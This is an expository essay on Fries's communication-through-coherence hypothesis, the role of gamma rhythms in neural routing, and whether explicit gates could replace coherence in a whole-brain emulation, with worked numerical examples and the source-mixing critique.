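# Communication through coherence, and whether explicit gating could replace it in a brain emulation

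## The question and the terms it needs

Communication through coherence (CTC) is a hypothesis about how the brain controls which signals reach which targets. Pascal Fries proposed it in *A mechanism for cognitive dynamics* (2005). Groups of neurons have rhythms, and according to CTC, one group affects another effectively only when their rhythms are coordinated in time. The hypothesis matters for brain emulation, which aims to reproduce a brain's workings in a computer, because a coarse emulation might omit the rhythms and route signals by some simpler means.

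A simple experiment shows the problem that CTC addresses. A person stares at a cross in the middle of a screen, with a red patch to its left and a green patch to its right. An experimenter asks them to press a button whenever the red patch flickers, and they do so while ignoring the green flickers. When the experimenter asks for green instead, they do the reverse. The light on the retina is the same in both cases, yet the same flicker leads to a button press in only one of them.

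People can shift their attention like this within a few hundred milliseconds, which is too fast for the brain's wiring to change. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the quickest structural changes at synapses (the junctions between neurons) at minutes, and the remodelling of a neuron's branches at days or weeks. So the pathways from both patches to the hand must exist all along, and something must change which of them has an effect. Changing which signals reach which targets while the wiring stays the same is called routing. Routing is hardest to explain where pathways merge. A neuron further along in the visual system receives input from many earlier ones, and both patches may drive it at once, but it has only one output. For that output to follow the red patch, something has to favour the red input over the green one, and be able to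 favour the green a moment later.

### Spikes, rhythms and coherence

A neuron sends signals as spikes, voltage pulses about a millisecond long that travel along its output fibre to synapses on other neurons. Its firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. At an excitatory synapse, an arriving spike raises the receiving neuron's voltage towards the threshold at which that neuron fires its own spike. At an inhibitory synapse, an arriving spike holds the voltage down.

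The leaky integrate-and-fire model is one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, the voltage adds up the incoming current while leaking back towards its resting level. If the voltage crosses the threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. The leak makes the timing of inputs matter. Ten input spikes that arrive within two milliseconds add up before the voltage leaks away, but the same ten spread over a tenth of a second may never bring it to the threshold. Two inputs with equal firing rates can therefore have quite different effects.

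Groups of neurons often show a rhythm, or oscillation, which is a regular rise and fall in the group's activity or in its excitability (how readily its neurons respond to input). The rhythms that matter most for CTC are in the gamma band, which Fries's *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015) places at 30 to 90 cycles per second, so one cycle lasts 11 to 33 milliseconds. The phase of a rhythm is its position in the cycle, given as an angle, with 0° at the peak, 180° half a cycle later, and 360° (the same as 0°) at the next peak.

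Suppose groups A and B both run at 40 cycles per second, so each peaks every 25 milliseconds, and B always peaks 5 milliseconds after A. Five milliseconds is a fifth of the cycle, so B always trails A by 72°. A and B are coherent because this phase difference stays constant, even though their peaks never coincide. Now suppose group C runs at 50 cycles per second and starts at a peak together with A. At A's next peak, C has gone through one and a quarter cycles and is 90° ahead. At A's following two peaks, C is 180° and then 270° ahead, and after 100 milliseconds the two peak together again because C has gained a whole cycle. A and C are not coherent, since the phase difference between them keeps changing.

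Coherence puts a number on this, from 0 for no steady relation to 1 for a perfect one. Picture each measured phase difference θ as an arrow of length one pointing in the direction of that angle. The coherence is the length of the average arrow:

coherence = |e^(iθ₁) + e^(iθ₂) + … + e^(iθ_N)| / N

For A and B, every arrow points at 72°, so the average has length 1. For A and C, the four arrows point in opposite directions and cancel, so the average has length 0. Three arrows at 0° and one at 90° would give √10/4, or about 0.79. The measure that researchers usually apply to recordings also weights each measurement by how strong the two rhythms are at that moment. Synchrony, by contrast, means activity at matching times, so A and B would be synchronous only if the 5-millisecond lag were zero.

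Fries proposes that the rise and fall of a neuronal group's excitability opens and closes short windows for communication, so that only groups with coherent rhythms have windows that match. A modeller can also route signals without rhythms by using an explicit gate, a variable that directly sets how strongly a connection passes its signal. With the gate at 0.9 for the red input and 0.1 for the green, the receiving unit mostly follows red, and swapping the two numbers makes it mostly follow green.

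### Emulation and its levels of detail

An emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce the workings of a particular brain at some chosen level of detail. The standard account comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causal dynamics that produce them. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary.

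Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. A system has a state x, which changes under input I by a rule f, and a rule g turns the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same output for the same series of inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it does this and F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

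Whether a model without rhythms can count as an emulation depends on which variables x contains. If x contains only the average firing rate of each group of neurons and the current strength of each connection between groups, a model with gates could follow the same rule as the brain, and would then count as an emulation at that level. If x also contains phases, a model without rhythms has no variables that correspond to them, so it can be at most a simulation. The formal definition does not determine which x is right.

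Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven candidate levels. At level 1 the model contains high-level representations of information, as in classic AI, and at level 2 it contains whole brain regions and the connections between them. Level 3 represents the time-averaged activity of neuron populations, and level 4 adds spikes. Level 5 adds electrical detail inside the neuron, such as ion channels and currents, along with the effects of modulating chemicals. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. The remaining levels go down through proteins and single molecules to quantum interactions at level 11.

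An emulation at level 4 or finer doesn't need rhythms added separately. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that if coherent oscillations emerge from the low-level properties of neurons and networks, a correct and complete simulation of those properties will produce the coherence. Rhythms become optional at level 3, where keeping them depends on the length of time the model averages over. An average over a tenth of a second flattens a rhythm of 40 cycles per second, which rises and falls four times in that span, while an average over two milliseconds preserves it.

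Scale separation could justify the coarser average. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term for cases in which the slow, large-scale behaviour of a system is not sensitive to its fast, small-scale details. Computers have this property, since one can emulate a chip's logic without tracking its electric currents, but turbulent fluids do not. If Fries is right about CTC, a phase shift of a few milliseconds can determine what a person does several hundred milliseconds later. Scale separation could still hold at level 3, because the phase may matter only through its effect on how well a signal gets across, and a single slowly changing gate might capture that effect. Whether it can is an empirical question, and most of the dispute about gates depends on the answer.

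Opinions on the necessary level have never had much evidence behind them. Sandberg and Bostrom's informal poll at the workshop found a consensus around levels 4 to 6, though two participants were more hopeful about coarser models and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still treated the question as open and as one that only experiments can answer. The website for their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, does define a minimal brain emulation as one that, among other things, models neurons at least as single points and runs at the timescale of spikes. This excludes any model of averaged populations, with or without rhythms. But the definition is not evidence that a coarser model would get the routing wrong.

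The latest survey, by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues (*Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*, 2026), shifts the emphasis from what a model needs to what anyone can measure. The University of Warwick describes it in *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* The survey's "measurement-defined emulation scale" ties how faithful a model of a living person's brain can be to the resolution and completeness of the measurements behind it, and to how well new measurements can update it. For a human brain of some 86 billion neurons, Zhang and colleagues expect a patchwork of electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI scans of the whole brain. Such data contain little information about when single neurons fire. The first models of individual human brains will therefore probably be coarse, and their builders will have to decide how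 to handle rhythms.

Computing time also favors simpler models. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a spiking model of the adult fruit fly's brain with 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. This is a whole brain, but a small one, and its neurons are very simplified. The paper also reports that simulating ten seconds of activity in a spiking model of an entire hemisphere takes about 200 core-hours on a 768-core supercomputer. Spread evenly over the machine, that is roughly sixteen minutes of computing, more than ninety times slower than real time. A simpler model would run faster, but using one requires some reason to think that the omitted parts do not matter. A connectome, the complete map of a brain's neurons and their connections, cannot supply that reason alone, because it does not show which subset of neurons suffices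 for a given computation at a given accuracy. *ApproxBrain* (2026) makes this point about reduced models of nervous systems.

### Four designs

Four designs cover the main choices about rhythm.

| Design | What it tracks | What routes the signals | Where the rhythms are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated model | Average activity of groups of neurons | Explicit gates | Nowhere |
| Rhythmic rate model | Activity of groups, in steps short enough to follow each cycle | Calculated rhythms | In the calculated activity |
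| Spiking model | Spike times of single neurons | Whatever the simulated circuit does, coherence included | In the timing of the calculated spikes |
| Oscillating hardware | Physical quantities, such as voltages, in its own parts | Physical synchronization between the parts | In the device itself |

Oscillating hardware differs in kind from the others because some part of it physically oscillates, and other parts fall into step through physical coupling. A rhythmic rate model on an ordinary computer stores numbers that represent rising and falling activity, so no part of the chip has to rise and fall forty times a second. The model could run at a thousandth of normal speed and produce the same results. This difference may not matter for routing, but some views about consciousness give it more weight.

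### Routing and consciousness

Two questions about the gated model are easily confused. The routing question is whether its gates would send the same signals to the same targets as the brain does, across the range of conditions a brain meets. The consciousness question is whether a model that did this would also have the original brain's experiences. Matching the brain's routing perfectly would not answer the consciousness question, and a recording that shows coherence rising with attention is much more direct evidence about routing than about consciousness.

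Writers on emulation mostly avoid the second one. Sandberg and Bostrom include "mind emulation", in which the emulation has the same kind of subjective experience as the original, among their criteria of success, but set it aside along with the other criteria that depend on philosophy. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out.

Functionalism makes yes seem the natural answer. It holds that each kind of mental state is defined by its causal role: what causes it, how it affects other mental states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, any system with a state that plays that role has the mental state, whether the system is a network of living cells or a running program.

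Functionalists still have to say how finely to describe the role, and the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks this causes trouble for emulation. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, starts from the hope that copying a person's connectome would copy the person's psychology. But the connectome omits much that plainly affects psychology, including hormones such as testosterone and neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, which are chemicals that alter how neurons and synapses behave. Drugs can bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring. Mandelbaum quotes the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who note that neuromodulators can switch a whole circuit on or off and change the frequency and phase relationships of the patterns it generates. So even a perfect wiring diagram would not tell a modeller which groups of neurons are coherent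 at a given moment.

Mandelbaum then poses a dilemma. One option is to keep functionalism but move the relevant roles below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. Emulation would then lose its main advantage, because the finer the relevant detail, the more a builder must measure and understand. The other option is the biological theory of consciousness, which Mandelbaum associates with the philosopher Ned Block. It holds that experience depends on the specific biological machinery of brains. If this theory is true, functionalism is false of consciousness, even if it is a good account of belief. Rival theories are more compatible with emulation. One is global workspace theory, on which a content is conscious when it is available to many systems across the brain. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility.

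The case against the bare connectome is convincing, but few serious proposals rely on the connectome alone. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 already includes the states of modulation that Mandelbaum finds missing. The evidence about drugs also does not show that a model needs the chemicals themselves. A modeller could represent serotonin by its effects on neurons, with a few variables for each region, just as a gate represents coherence by its effect on a connection. A functionalist can accept both replacements if nothing else in the causal role depends on what they leave out. Mandelbaum warns that an emulation might have to copy the brain molecule for molecule, which is possible, but the examples from pharmacology do not make it likely.

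The biological theory is harder to accommodate. On Block's version, only machines with the right biology can be conscious. That would rule out the gated model, a spiking model with every rhythm in place, and very probably oscillating hardware too, since electronic oscillators are not neurons. Replacing coherence with a gate can affect consciousness only if something other than a biological brain can be conscious.

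## How coherence could select which signals get through

Fries's 2005 theory builds on the tendency of active neurons to oscillate as a group, which makes them receptive to input for only part of each cycle. Near the peak of the rhythm, the neurons are close to their firing threshold, so a small extra input makes them fire. Half a cycle later, inhibition holds their voltage down and the same input is too weak to have that effect.

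The window also applies to output. Neurons close to threshold are the ones that spike, so the group's spikes bunch together near the peak and leave as a volley, a burst from many neurons within a few milliseconds. The volley affects a second group if it arrives while that group's window is open, and is mostly lost otherwise. Coherent groups can get this timing right on every cycle, which other groups do only by chance.

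Fries concludes that coherence helps communication and that a lack of coherence prevents it. Explaining routing requires the second claim. When a person ignores the green patch, the green signal has to fail even though its wiring is intact, and a theory in which coherence only boosted the red signal would not explain that failure.

Coherence alone does not guarantee that a signal gets through. If every volley arrives in the middle of the receiver's inhibition, the two rhythms have a coherence of 1 but nothing gets through. *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* reports that researchers usually take coherence as a sign that the phases are aligned to give the input its greatest effect. That inference requires a further assumption about which phase difference the two groups have settled on.

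### Why neurons have to select

Neurons have to select among their inputs because pathways converge. In *Neuronal gamma-band synchronization as a fundamental process in cortical computation* (2009), Fries points out that convergence makes neurons both selective and invariant. A neuron that responds to faces but not to trees is selective, and if it responds to a face anywhere in a large part of the scene, it is also invariant. It gets its invariance by collecting input from that whole area, so a face and a tree in the area both drive it at once, as the red and green patches do. Fries argues that a neuron can be selective and invariant at once only if something divides the converging input into segments and lets one through at a time, and proposes that gamma synchronization does this.

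### How a circuit produces a gamma rhythm

The main excitatory neurons of the cortex are pyramidal cells, and most of its inhibitory neurons are interneurons, which connect to cells nearby. When outside drive makes the pyramidal cells fire, their spikes excite the interneurons, which fire a few milliseconds later and silence the pyramidal cells. The interneurons then lose their source of excitation and fall silent too. Once the inhibition wears off, the pyramidal cells fire again, and the cycle repeats without needing a pacemaker cell.

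Researchers call this mechanism pyramidal-interneuron network gamma, or PING. Interneurons can also produce a gamma rhythm by inhibiting one another and firing together each time the inhibition fades. *Synchronization Through Uncorrelated Noise in Excitatory-Inhibitory Networks* (2022) lists this as the other main mechanism. In a review, Buzsáki and Wang (2012) conclude that gamma rhythms always depend on inhibition around the cell body and typically arise from excitation and inhibition acting together.

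The length of the cycle depends on how strong the inhibition is, how long it lasts and how strong the outside drive is. Börgers, in a textbook chapter on PING, gives about 10 milliseconds as the time constant with which the fast inhibitory synapses decay, and notes that the gamma cycle is a small multiple of this. A rough calculation shows how drive comes in. If inhibition decays exponentially with that time constant, the fraction left after t milliseconds is

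e^(−t/10)

If inhibition decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a weakly driven group can fire again only when 10% of the peak inhibition is left, the group must wait 10 × ln 10, or about 23 milliseconds. This gives a rhythm of 43 cycles per second. A more strongly driven group might fire when 13.5% is left, which takes 20 milliseconds and gives 50 cycles per second. The percentages are illustrative, and the calculation ignores the few milliseconds that the interneurons take to fire, but it explains why a stronger drive should produce a faster rhythm. In *Rhythms for Cognition*, Fries reports that an attended stimulus produces a stronger and faster gamma rhythm than an ignored one.

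Real gamma rhythms come in short episodes, and the size and spacing of their waves change from one cycle to the next. The examples below simplify this by using steady frequencies.

### Why excitation escapes the inhibition that follows it

A volley that reaches a new group excites its pyramidal cells and interneurons at nearly the same time. The interneurons take a moment to reach threshold, and their spikes must then cross another synapse before they can inhibit the pyramidal cells. Suppose this takes 4 milliseconds. If the volley's excitation builds up within 2 milliseconds, the pyramidal cells can fire before any inhibition arrives. If it builds up over 50 milliseconds, the inhibition follows 4 milliseconds behind and cancels most of the excitation as it builds. Fries argues for the gamma band in particular because a gamma rhythm changes excitation quickly enough to stay ahead of the inhibition,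 which a much slower rise would not do.

The receiver's cycle therefore has a short period of excitation and a longer period of inhibition. Its window for input takes up only a small part of the cycle, which helps keep other signals out.

### An example with two senders

Suppose the receiver runs at 50 cycles per second, so its cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, and its window is open for the first 5 milliseconds of each cycle. Sender A responds to the red patch and sender B to the green one. All the numbers here are illustrative.

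Sender A also runs at 50 cycles per second, in step with the receiver. Each of its volleys arrives 2 milliseconds after the window opens, so all 50 volleys get through each second.

Sender B runs at 43 cycles per second, so its volleys come every 23.3 milliseconds, and each arrives 3.3 milliseconds later in the receiver's cycle than the one before. If the first arrives just as the window opens, the next six arrive 3.3, 6.5, 9.8, 13.0, 16.3 and 19.5 milliseconds into the cycle. The eighth has drifted past the end of the cycle and arrives 2.8 milliseconds into a new one. The volleys drift through the receiver's whole cycle seven times a second, and 11 of the 43 arrive while the window is open.

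So the receiver gets 50 effective volleys a second from A and 11 from B, even though the synapses from both are equally strong and A sends only 16% more volleys. Timing accounts for nearly all of the difference. Because B drifts relative to the receiver, about a quarter of its volleys still get through, the same fraction of the cycle that the window occupies. A narrower window would let through fewer. If B ran at exactly 50 cycles per second but half a cycle out of step, none of its volleys would arrive in the window. But B would then be fully coherent with the receiver, and recordings from monkeys show reduced coherence on the ignored pathway. Drifting fits those recordings better.

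The theory therefore needs more than an open or closed window if a lack of coherence is to *prevent* communication. Fries's 2005 paper inspired *Gamma oscillations and stimulus selection* (Börgers and Kopell, 2008), which found two further effects that help the dominant input. One is that the receiver's inhibitory spikes come at times that favour an input that has entrained the receiver over a rival with another frequency or phase.

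Inhibition also makes the receiving neurons leakier, which favours an input whose spikes arrive close together. For example, suppose ten spikes each raise a neuron's voltage by 1 millivolt, and the neuron needs 6 millivolts to fire. Without inhibition, the voltage might leak away with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Ten spikes spread evenly over 2 milliseconds then bring the voltage to 9.5 millivolts, and ten spread over 18 milliseconds bring it to 6.6, so both inputs make the neuron fire. If inhibition shortens the time constant to 5 milliseconds, the tightly timed input still brings the voltage to 8.3 millivolts, but the loosely timed one brings it to only 3.0, and the neuron doesn't fire. A loosely timed input can therefore fail to make the neuron fire even if some of its spikes arrive at a good moment.

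### How one sender captures the receiver

In the example, the receiver was in step with A from the start. Some mechanism has to put it in step with A, and has to switch it to the other sender when the person turns to the green patch. The 2005 version of the theory did not include a specific biophysical mechanism for this, as *Top-down control of cortical gamma-band communication via pulvinar induced phase shifts* (2017) notes. *Rhythms for Cognition* proposes selective entrainment, in which the attended sender's rhythm pulls the receiver into step and its rival's rhythm does not.

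Entrainment can occur whenever oscillators are able to adjust their rhythms to one another, which is how *A quantitative theory of gamma synchronization in macaque V1* (2017) defines synchronization. A standard equation describes the simplest case. Let θ be the angle by which the sender is ahead of the receiver. Let Δf be the sender's frequency minus the frequency the receiver would have on its own, and let K be the strength of the sender's pull, both in cycles per second. Then

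rate of change of θ = Δf − K sin θ

The term K sin θ is how much the pull speeds up the receiver. Suppose the receiver would run at 45 cycles per second on its own and the sender runs at 50, so Δf is 5. If K is 8, θ stops changing when sin θ = 5/8, at about 39°. From then on both run at 50 cycles per second, with the receiver about 2 milliseconds behind. If K is 3, the pull is too weak to bring the receiver up to the sender's frequency, so the receiver keeps drifting relative to the sender.

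Attention strengthens the sender's rhythm as well as speeding it up. In the equation, a stronger rhythm has a larger K, so it can capture a receiver whose own frequency is further from the sender's. Once A has captured the receiver, B is unlikely to do the same, because B's phase drifts through all angles relative to the receiver's. B's pull speeds the receiver up for half of each drift cycle and slows it down for the other half, and the two effects roughly cancel.

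The higher frequency also helps A directly. Suppose A and B send volleys at the same moment. A's next volley arrives 20 milliseconds later, and B's arrives 3.3 milliseconds after that. By then A's volley has already made the receiver fire and started to excite its interneurons, so B's volley meets their inhibition. On the next cycle, B's volley arrives 6.5 milliseconds after A's and is even less effective.

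But this head start doesn't last. B's fifth volley after the common start arrives 3.7 milliseconds before one of A's, when the receiver's inhibition is wearing off, and it might make the receiver fire first. Fries also proposes that attention samples its targets 7 to 8 times per second, or once every 125 to 143 milliseconds. If each sampling cycle restarted both senders together, the restart would come at about the time B might get ahead. This is speculative, and the numbers in the example are invented, so the match may mean little. Still, it suggests one reason the theory might need a slow rhythm alongside the fast one.

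Entrainment is itself an effect of one group on another, so A must already communicate with the receiver to some extent before the two become coherent. According to *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* (2024), critics go further and hold that coherence results from communication, and definitive causal evidence is still lacking. Fries can allow for some influence at the start, since a few weak volleys could begin to pull the receiver into step, making each later volley more effective. But the theory requires the signal to get through better once the rhythms align.

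Gamma frequency varies with the size and contrast of the stimulus, so the receiver must also follow a sender whose frequency keeps changing. Critics have argued that this makes CTC difficult. According to *Top-down control of cortical gamma-band communication*, experiments have since shown that a receiving area can follow such changes, presumably because PING circuits entrain easily. A related worry is that the bright and dim parts of a single object would produce signals at different frequencies, which might not combine at later stages. Fries replies that the parts of an object usually stand out to a similar degree and receive similar attention, so their frequencies should be close.

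The reply is reasonable for most objects, but higher contrast also speeds up the gamma rhythm. A bright patch that someone is trying to ignore could therefore have a faster rhythm than a dim one they are attending to. The theory would then predict that the bright patch sometimes captures the receiver. This is not obviously a fault, since bright things do distract people.

In this account, attention acts on the senders. It selects red or green by changing the rhythms that drive the synapses from A and B onto the receiver, while the synapses keep the same strength. An explicit gate would change the strength of the connection. Fries attributes control of the gamma rhythm to slower rhythms of 8 to 20 cycles per second, in the alpha and beta bands, which run mostly from higher brain areas to lower ones. Something must still make the higher areas favour red, so the theory explains how a choice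 takes effect in the visual system but not how the brain makes it.

### Signals take time to travel

A spike may take a few milliseconds to reach a nearby group of neurons and tens of milliseconds to reach a distant one. In 2005, Fries argued that these delays are short enough compared with the cycle to do little harm. This holds for slow rhythms. At 10 cycles per second, a delay of 5 milliseconds is a twentieth of a cycle. At 50 cycles per second, the same delay is a quarter of a cycle, and a delay of 10 milliseconds is half a cycle. If the two groups peaked together, a volley delayed by half a cycle could arrive when the receiver is least responsive.

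The travel time is easy to accommodate when signals go in only one direction. If the receiver's rhythm trails the sender's by exactly that time, each volley arrives as the receiver's window opens. The 2005 theory therefore allowed a lag when one group of neurons entrains another. For signals in both directions, it proposed that the two groups oscillate with zero phase difference.

That proposal works only for certain delays. Let T be the length of the cycle, w the length of the window, and d the travel time in each direction. Suppose each group sends its volley just as its own window opens, and the second group's window opens L milliseconds after the first's. The first group's volley then arrives d − L milliseconds after the second group's window opens, and the volley going back arrives d + L milliseconds after the first group's window opens, in both cases leaving out whole cycles. Both numbers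 must lie between 0 and w. Adding them removes L:

0 ≤ 2d < 2w, leaving out whole cycles of length T

With a 20-millisecond cycle and a 5-millisecond window, two groups can communicate in both directions with zero lag if the delay is under 5 milliseconds, or half a cycle apart if the delay is 10 to 15 milliseconds. No lag works for delays between 5 and 10 milliseconds, because any lag that helps one direction harms the other. The model in *Phase-Coherence Transitions and Communication in the Gamma Range between Delay-Coupled Neuronal Populations* behaves similarly. Its two groups of spiking neurons excite each other after a delay, and as the delay changes, they switch between peaking together and peaking half a cycle apart at particular gamma frequencies.

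Bastos, Vezoli and Fries (2015), in *Communication through coherence with inter-areal delays*, abandoned the zero-phase account after recordings had shown that gamma synchronization between brain areas involves a lag. In their revised version, two areas communicate through two separate one-way channels, each with its own delay. They review evidence that the channels going up the visual hierarchy differ in anatomy and frequency from those coming down. *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* (2023) describes a split of this kind in the primate brain. Gamma influence is stronger from lower areas to higher ones, while beta influence is stronger in the other direction and also strengthens the gamma influence going up. The slower rhythm on the way down also makes delays less of a problem, since a 5-millisecond delay is only 27° of a cycle at 15 cycles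 per second.

The revision makes the theory more plausible but also harder to refute. The original version predicted zero lag, which recordings could contradict. A version that accepts any lag could explain almost any steady phase relation. The revised theory makes a specific prediction about lag only if the lag on each pathway must fit that pathway's travel time, which researchers can measure separately, for instance by stimulating one area and timing the response in the other.

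### Two neighbouring ideas

People often mention CTC together with binding by synchrony, an older hypothesis about the same gamma rhythms. A display with a red square and a green circle activates neurons that respond to red, green, squares and circles. A display with a green square and a red circle would activate the same four sets of neurons, so their activity alone does not show which colour goes with which shape, which is an example of the binding problem. Binding by synchrony proposes that neurons responding to features of the same object fire in synchrony, so in the first display the "red" neurons fire with the "square" neurons and the "green" neurons with the "circle" neurons. *Surface color and predictability determine contextual modulation of V1 firing* (2019) describes how research on gamma synchronization began with this idea and later turned to communication between groups.

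Binding by synchrony is about how spike timing represents what belongs together, whereas CTC is about whether a signal has an effect at its target. *Phase Difference between Model Cortical Areas Determines Level of Information Transfer* draws a related distinction between oscillations as tags, which mark cells as part of one assembly, and as filters, which make a receiver respond only to certain phases or frequencies. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. If both are true, replacing the filter with a gate would not replace the tag, and a model without rhythms would need some other way to record that the square is red.

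In 2010, Ole Jensen and Ali Mazaheri proposed the other related idea, gating by inhibition, in which the brain routes signals by suppressing the areas it does not need. The alpha rhythm, at 8 to 13 cycles per second, suppresses an area with a pulse of inhibition about every 100 milliseconds. The stronger the rhythm, the longer each pulse keeps the area quiet. Strong alpha might leave an area 30 milliseconds of useful time in each cycle, enough for one gamma cycle of 20 milliseconds, while weak alpha might leave it 70 milliseconds, enough for three. When someone attends to the left, alpha weakens over the right half of the brain, which handles the left side of the scene, and strengthens over the left half. Despite its name, this mechanism is a rhythm in living tissue, not an explicit gate in a model.

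Gating by inhibition needs no particular phase relation between sender and receiver, because it weakens the unwanted group's signals to all its targets. If one sender projects to two receivers, alpha inhibition of the unneeded receiver would also direct the signal to the other. Selective entrainment does not do this, because the sender's rhythm will tend to pull both receivers into step. The two hypotheses are compatible, and in *Rhythms for Cognition* Fries already gives alpha a role in holding signals back. But they have different consequences for a gated model. If alpha does most of the routing, a single slowly changing number for each area might reproduce much of it. If coherence does most of it, the model needs a number for each connection that follows changes in the phase relation between the two ends.

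### A theory of cognition

Fries's 2005 paper claims that a flexible pattern of coherence produces a flexible pattern of communication. This makes cognitive flexibility possible, meaning the ability to respond to the same input in different ways as the task changes. Neither that paper nor the abstract of *Rhythms for Cognition* claims that coherence makes anything conscious. The abstract concerns attention and describes the interplay of rhythms as making communication "effective, precise, and selective". Other researchers have related gamma rhythms to consciousness, as well as to perception, attention and memory.

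## Recordings and interventions in living brains

Critics of CTC think it reverses cause and effect. The rhythms of areas A and B might look aligned only because A's signals are arriving in B. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* calls this view "coherence through communication". If this view is right, a gated model can leave coherence out and still route signals correctly.

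Much of the evidence comes from the local field potential, the voltage an electrode records in the tissue around neurons. This voltage mostly reflects currents at the synapses of many nearby cells. The field potential in B therefore depends partly on spikes that B receives from A, so the two areas can have coherent field potentials even if B's neurons don't fire in step with A's.

### Recordings that link coherence to communication

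In 2007, *Modulation of neuronal interactions through neuronal synchronization* reported that the influence of groups of neurons on one another depends on the phase relation between their rhythms. The favourable phase relations came a few milliseconds before the stronger interactions, as one would expect if phase were the cause. The paper proposed that the pattern of synchronization flexibly determines the pattern of interactions. In *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input*, Lewis, Ni and colleagues (2021) class this kind of evidence, which they describe as phase-dependent covariation in power, as correlative. Power is the strength of a rhythm (its amplitude squared).

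The lead of a few milliseconds is suggestive but weak evidence that phase affects transmission. Estimating a phase takes at least a good part of a gamma cycle, so the lead is close to the limit of what the method can resolve. The researchers also did not control the phase relation. A burst of input from A to B would strengthen the rhythm the two groups share and steady their phase relation at the same time, even if phase had no effect on how well the input got through.

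Studies of attention in monkeys come closer to the example of the red and green patches. Two stimuli activate separate groups of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and both groups send signals to the same neurons in V4, a later area. Bosman and colleagues (2012) and Ferro and colleagues (2021) found that coherence between V1 and V4 was higher for the attended stimulus. Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023) summarize both studies in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*. Neither study found that attention changed the power of V1's gamma rhythm, but both found that it raised the rhythm's peak frequency.

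CTC predicts this pattern, since the attended sender is the coherent one. But Bosman's team recorded only field potentials, so their data show that V4 received a rhythm matching V1's but not whether this match made V4's neurons respond more to the attended input.

### How transmission alone can produce coherence

Marius Schneider, Martin Vinck and colleagues published the main challenge to the causal reading in December 2021. In their model, coherence can arise without coupled oscillators. When A's neurons fire in rhythmic volleys, each volley causes synaptic currents in A itself, through local connections, and in B, through longer ones. The field potentials in both areas then contain the same rhythm, delayed in B by the time the spikes take to travel there. Because this delay is constant, the areas are coherent even if B has no rhythm of its own.

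Dowdall and colleagues, who call this source mixing, write it as a sum. If x₁ is the sender's activity, w the strength of the connection and τ the travel time, the activity in the receiver is

x₂(t) = receiver's own activity + w × x₁(t − τ)

From this they derive the coherence at each frequency. Let α be the sender's power at that frequency divided by the receiver's own power there. Then

squared coherence = w²α / (1 + w²α)

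The squared coherence is the share of the receiver's power at that frequency that the sender's signal accounts for. With a connection strength of w = 0.35 and equal power in the two areas (α = 1), it is 0.11. It rises to 0.33 if the sender's power quadruples or the connection strength doubles. Coherence therefore depends on the anatomical connection and the sender's power, and it can change from moment to moment because power does.

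Source mixing also undermines an otherwise good test of CTC. The revised theory can predict that the phase lag on each pathway matches the time signals take to travel along it, but the copy in the sum above arrives late by exactly that time. A 3-millisecond delay at 60 cycles per second gives a lag of about 65° whether or not the lag helps signals get through.

The group tested the model on existing recordings and on new ones from mice and macaques. Schneider's talk *A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication* reports that changes in power explain changes in beta coherence between frontal and parietal areas, and in gamma coherence between V1 and the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye. The group also silenced a receiving area with light and found that coherence depended mainly on the synaptic input arriving from the sender. If it had depended on the receiver's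 neurons spiking in step with the sender, silencing them should have largely removed it.

The Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* (2022) compares coherence to a call across a street. The call produces matching sounds on both sides, but the person on the far side may not understand the language, or a passing truck may drown it out. Vinck concludes, "Coherence is not a prerequisite for communication".

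The challenge succeeds against any argument that infers effective communication directly from coherent field potentials. It does less damage to CTC's central claim, that the receiver's phase determines how much effect an input has. In the sum above, the input adds to the receiver's activity with the same strength w at every point in the receiver's cycle, so the model is built on the assumption that phase makes no difference to the input's effect. Coherence can arise under this assumption, but only an experiment on the effect of inputs can show whether the assumption is true.

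Keitel, Keitel and colleagues (2025) leave the dispute open in *Brain rhythms in cognition*, a position paper by 35 researchers. They note that inhibitory interneurons are crucial to brain rhythms but far fewer than excitatory neurons, so coherence in large-scale recordings might arise without excitatory neurons spiking in synchrony. If the source-mixing explanation holds up in experiments that perturb neurons directly, they write, neuroscientists may have to reconsider the role of rhythms in broadcasting signals across the brain.

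Coherence and communication could also share a cause. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* derives both from normalization, in which the activity of a neuron's neighbours scales down its response. In the theory, normalization makes the circuit resonate at certain frequencies. At those frequencies, coherence peaks and V1's activity best predicts that of V2, the next visual area. Both measures come from the same matrix of relations between signals, so they would be correlated in recordings even if neither caused the other.

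### Attention as a shift in frequency

Dowdall and colleagues argue that source mixing can explain why attention raised coherence without changing the power of V1's gamma rhythm, because attention changed the rhythm's frequency. In the formula, coherence depends on the ratio between V1's power and the receiver's own power at each frequency. The receiver's power varies with frequency, so a shift in the rhythm's frequency can change coherence.

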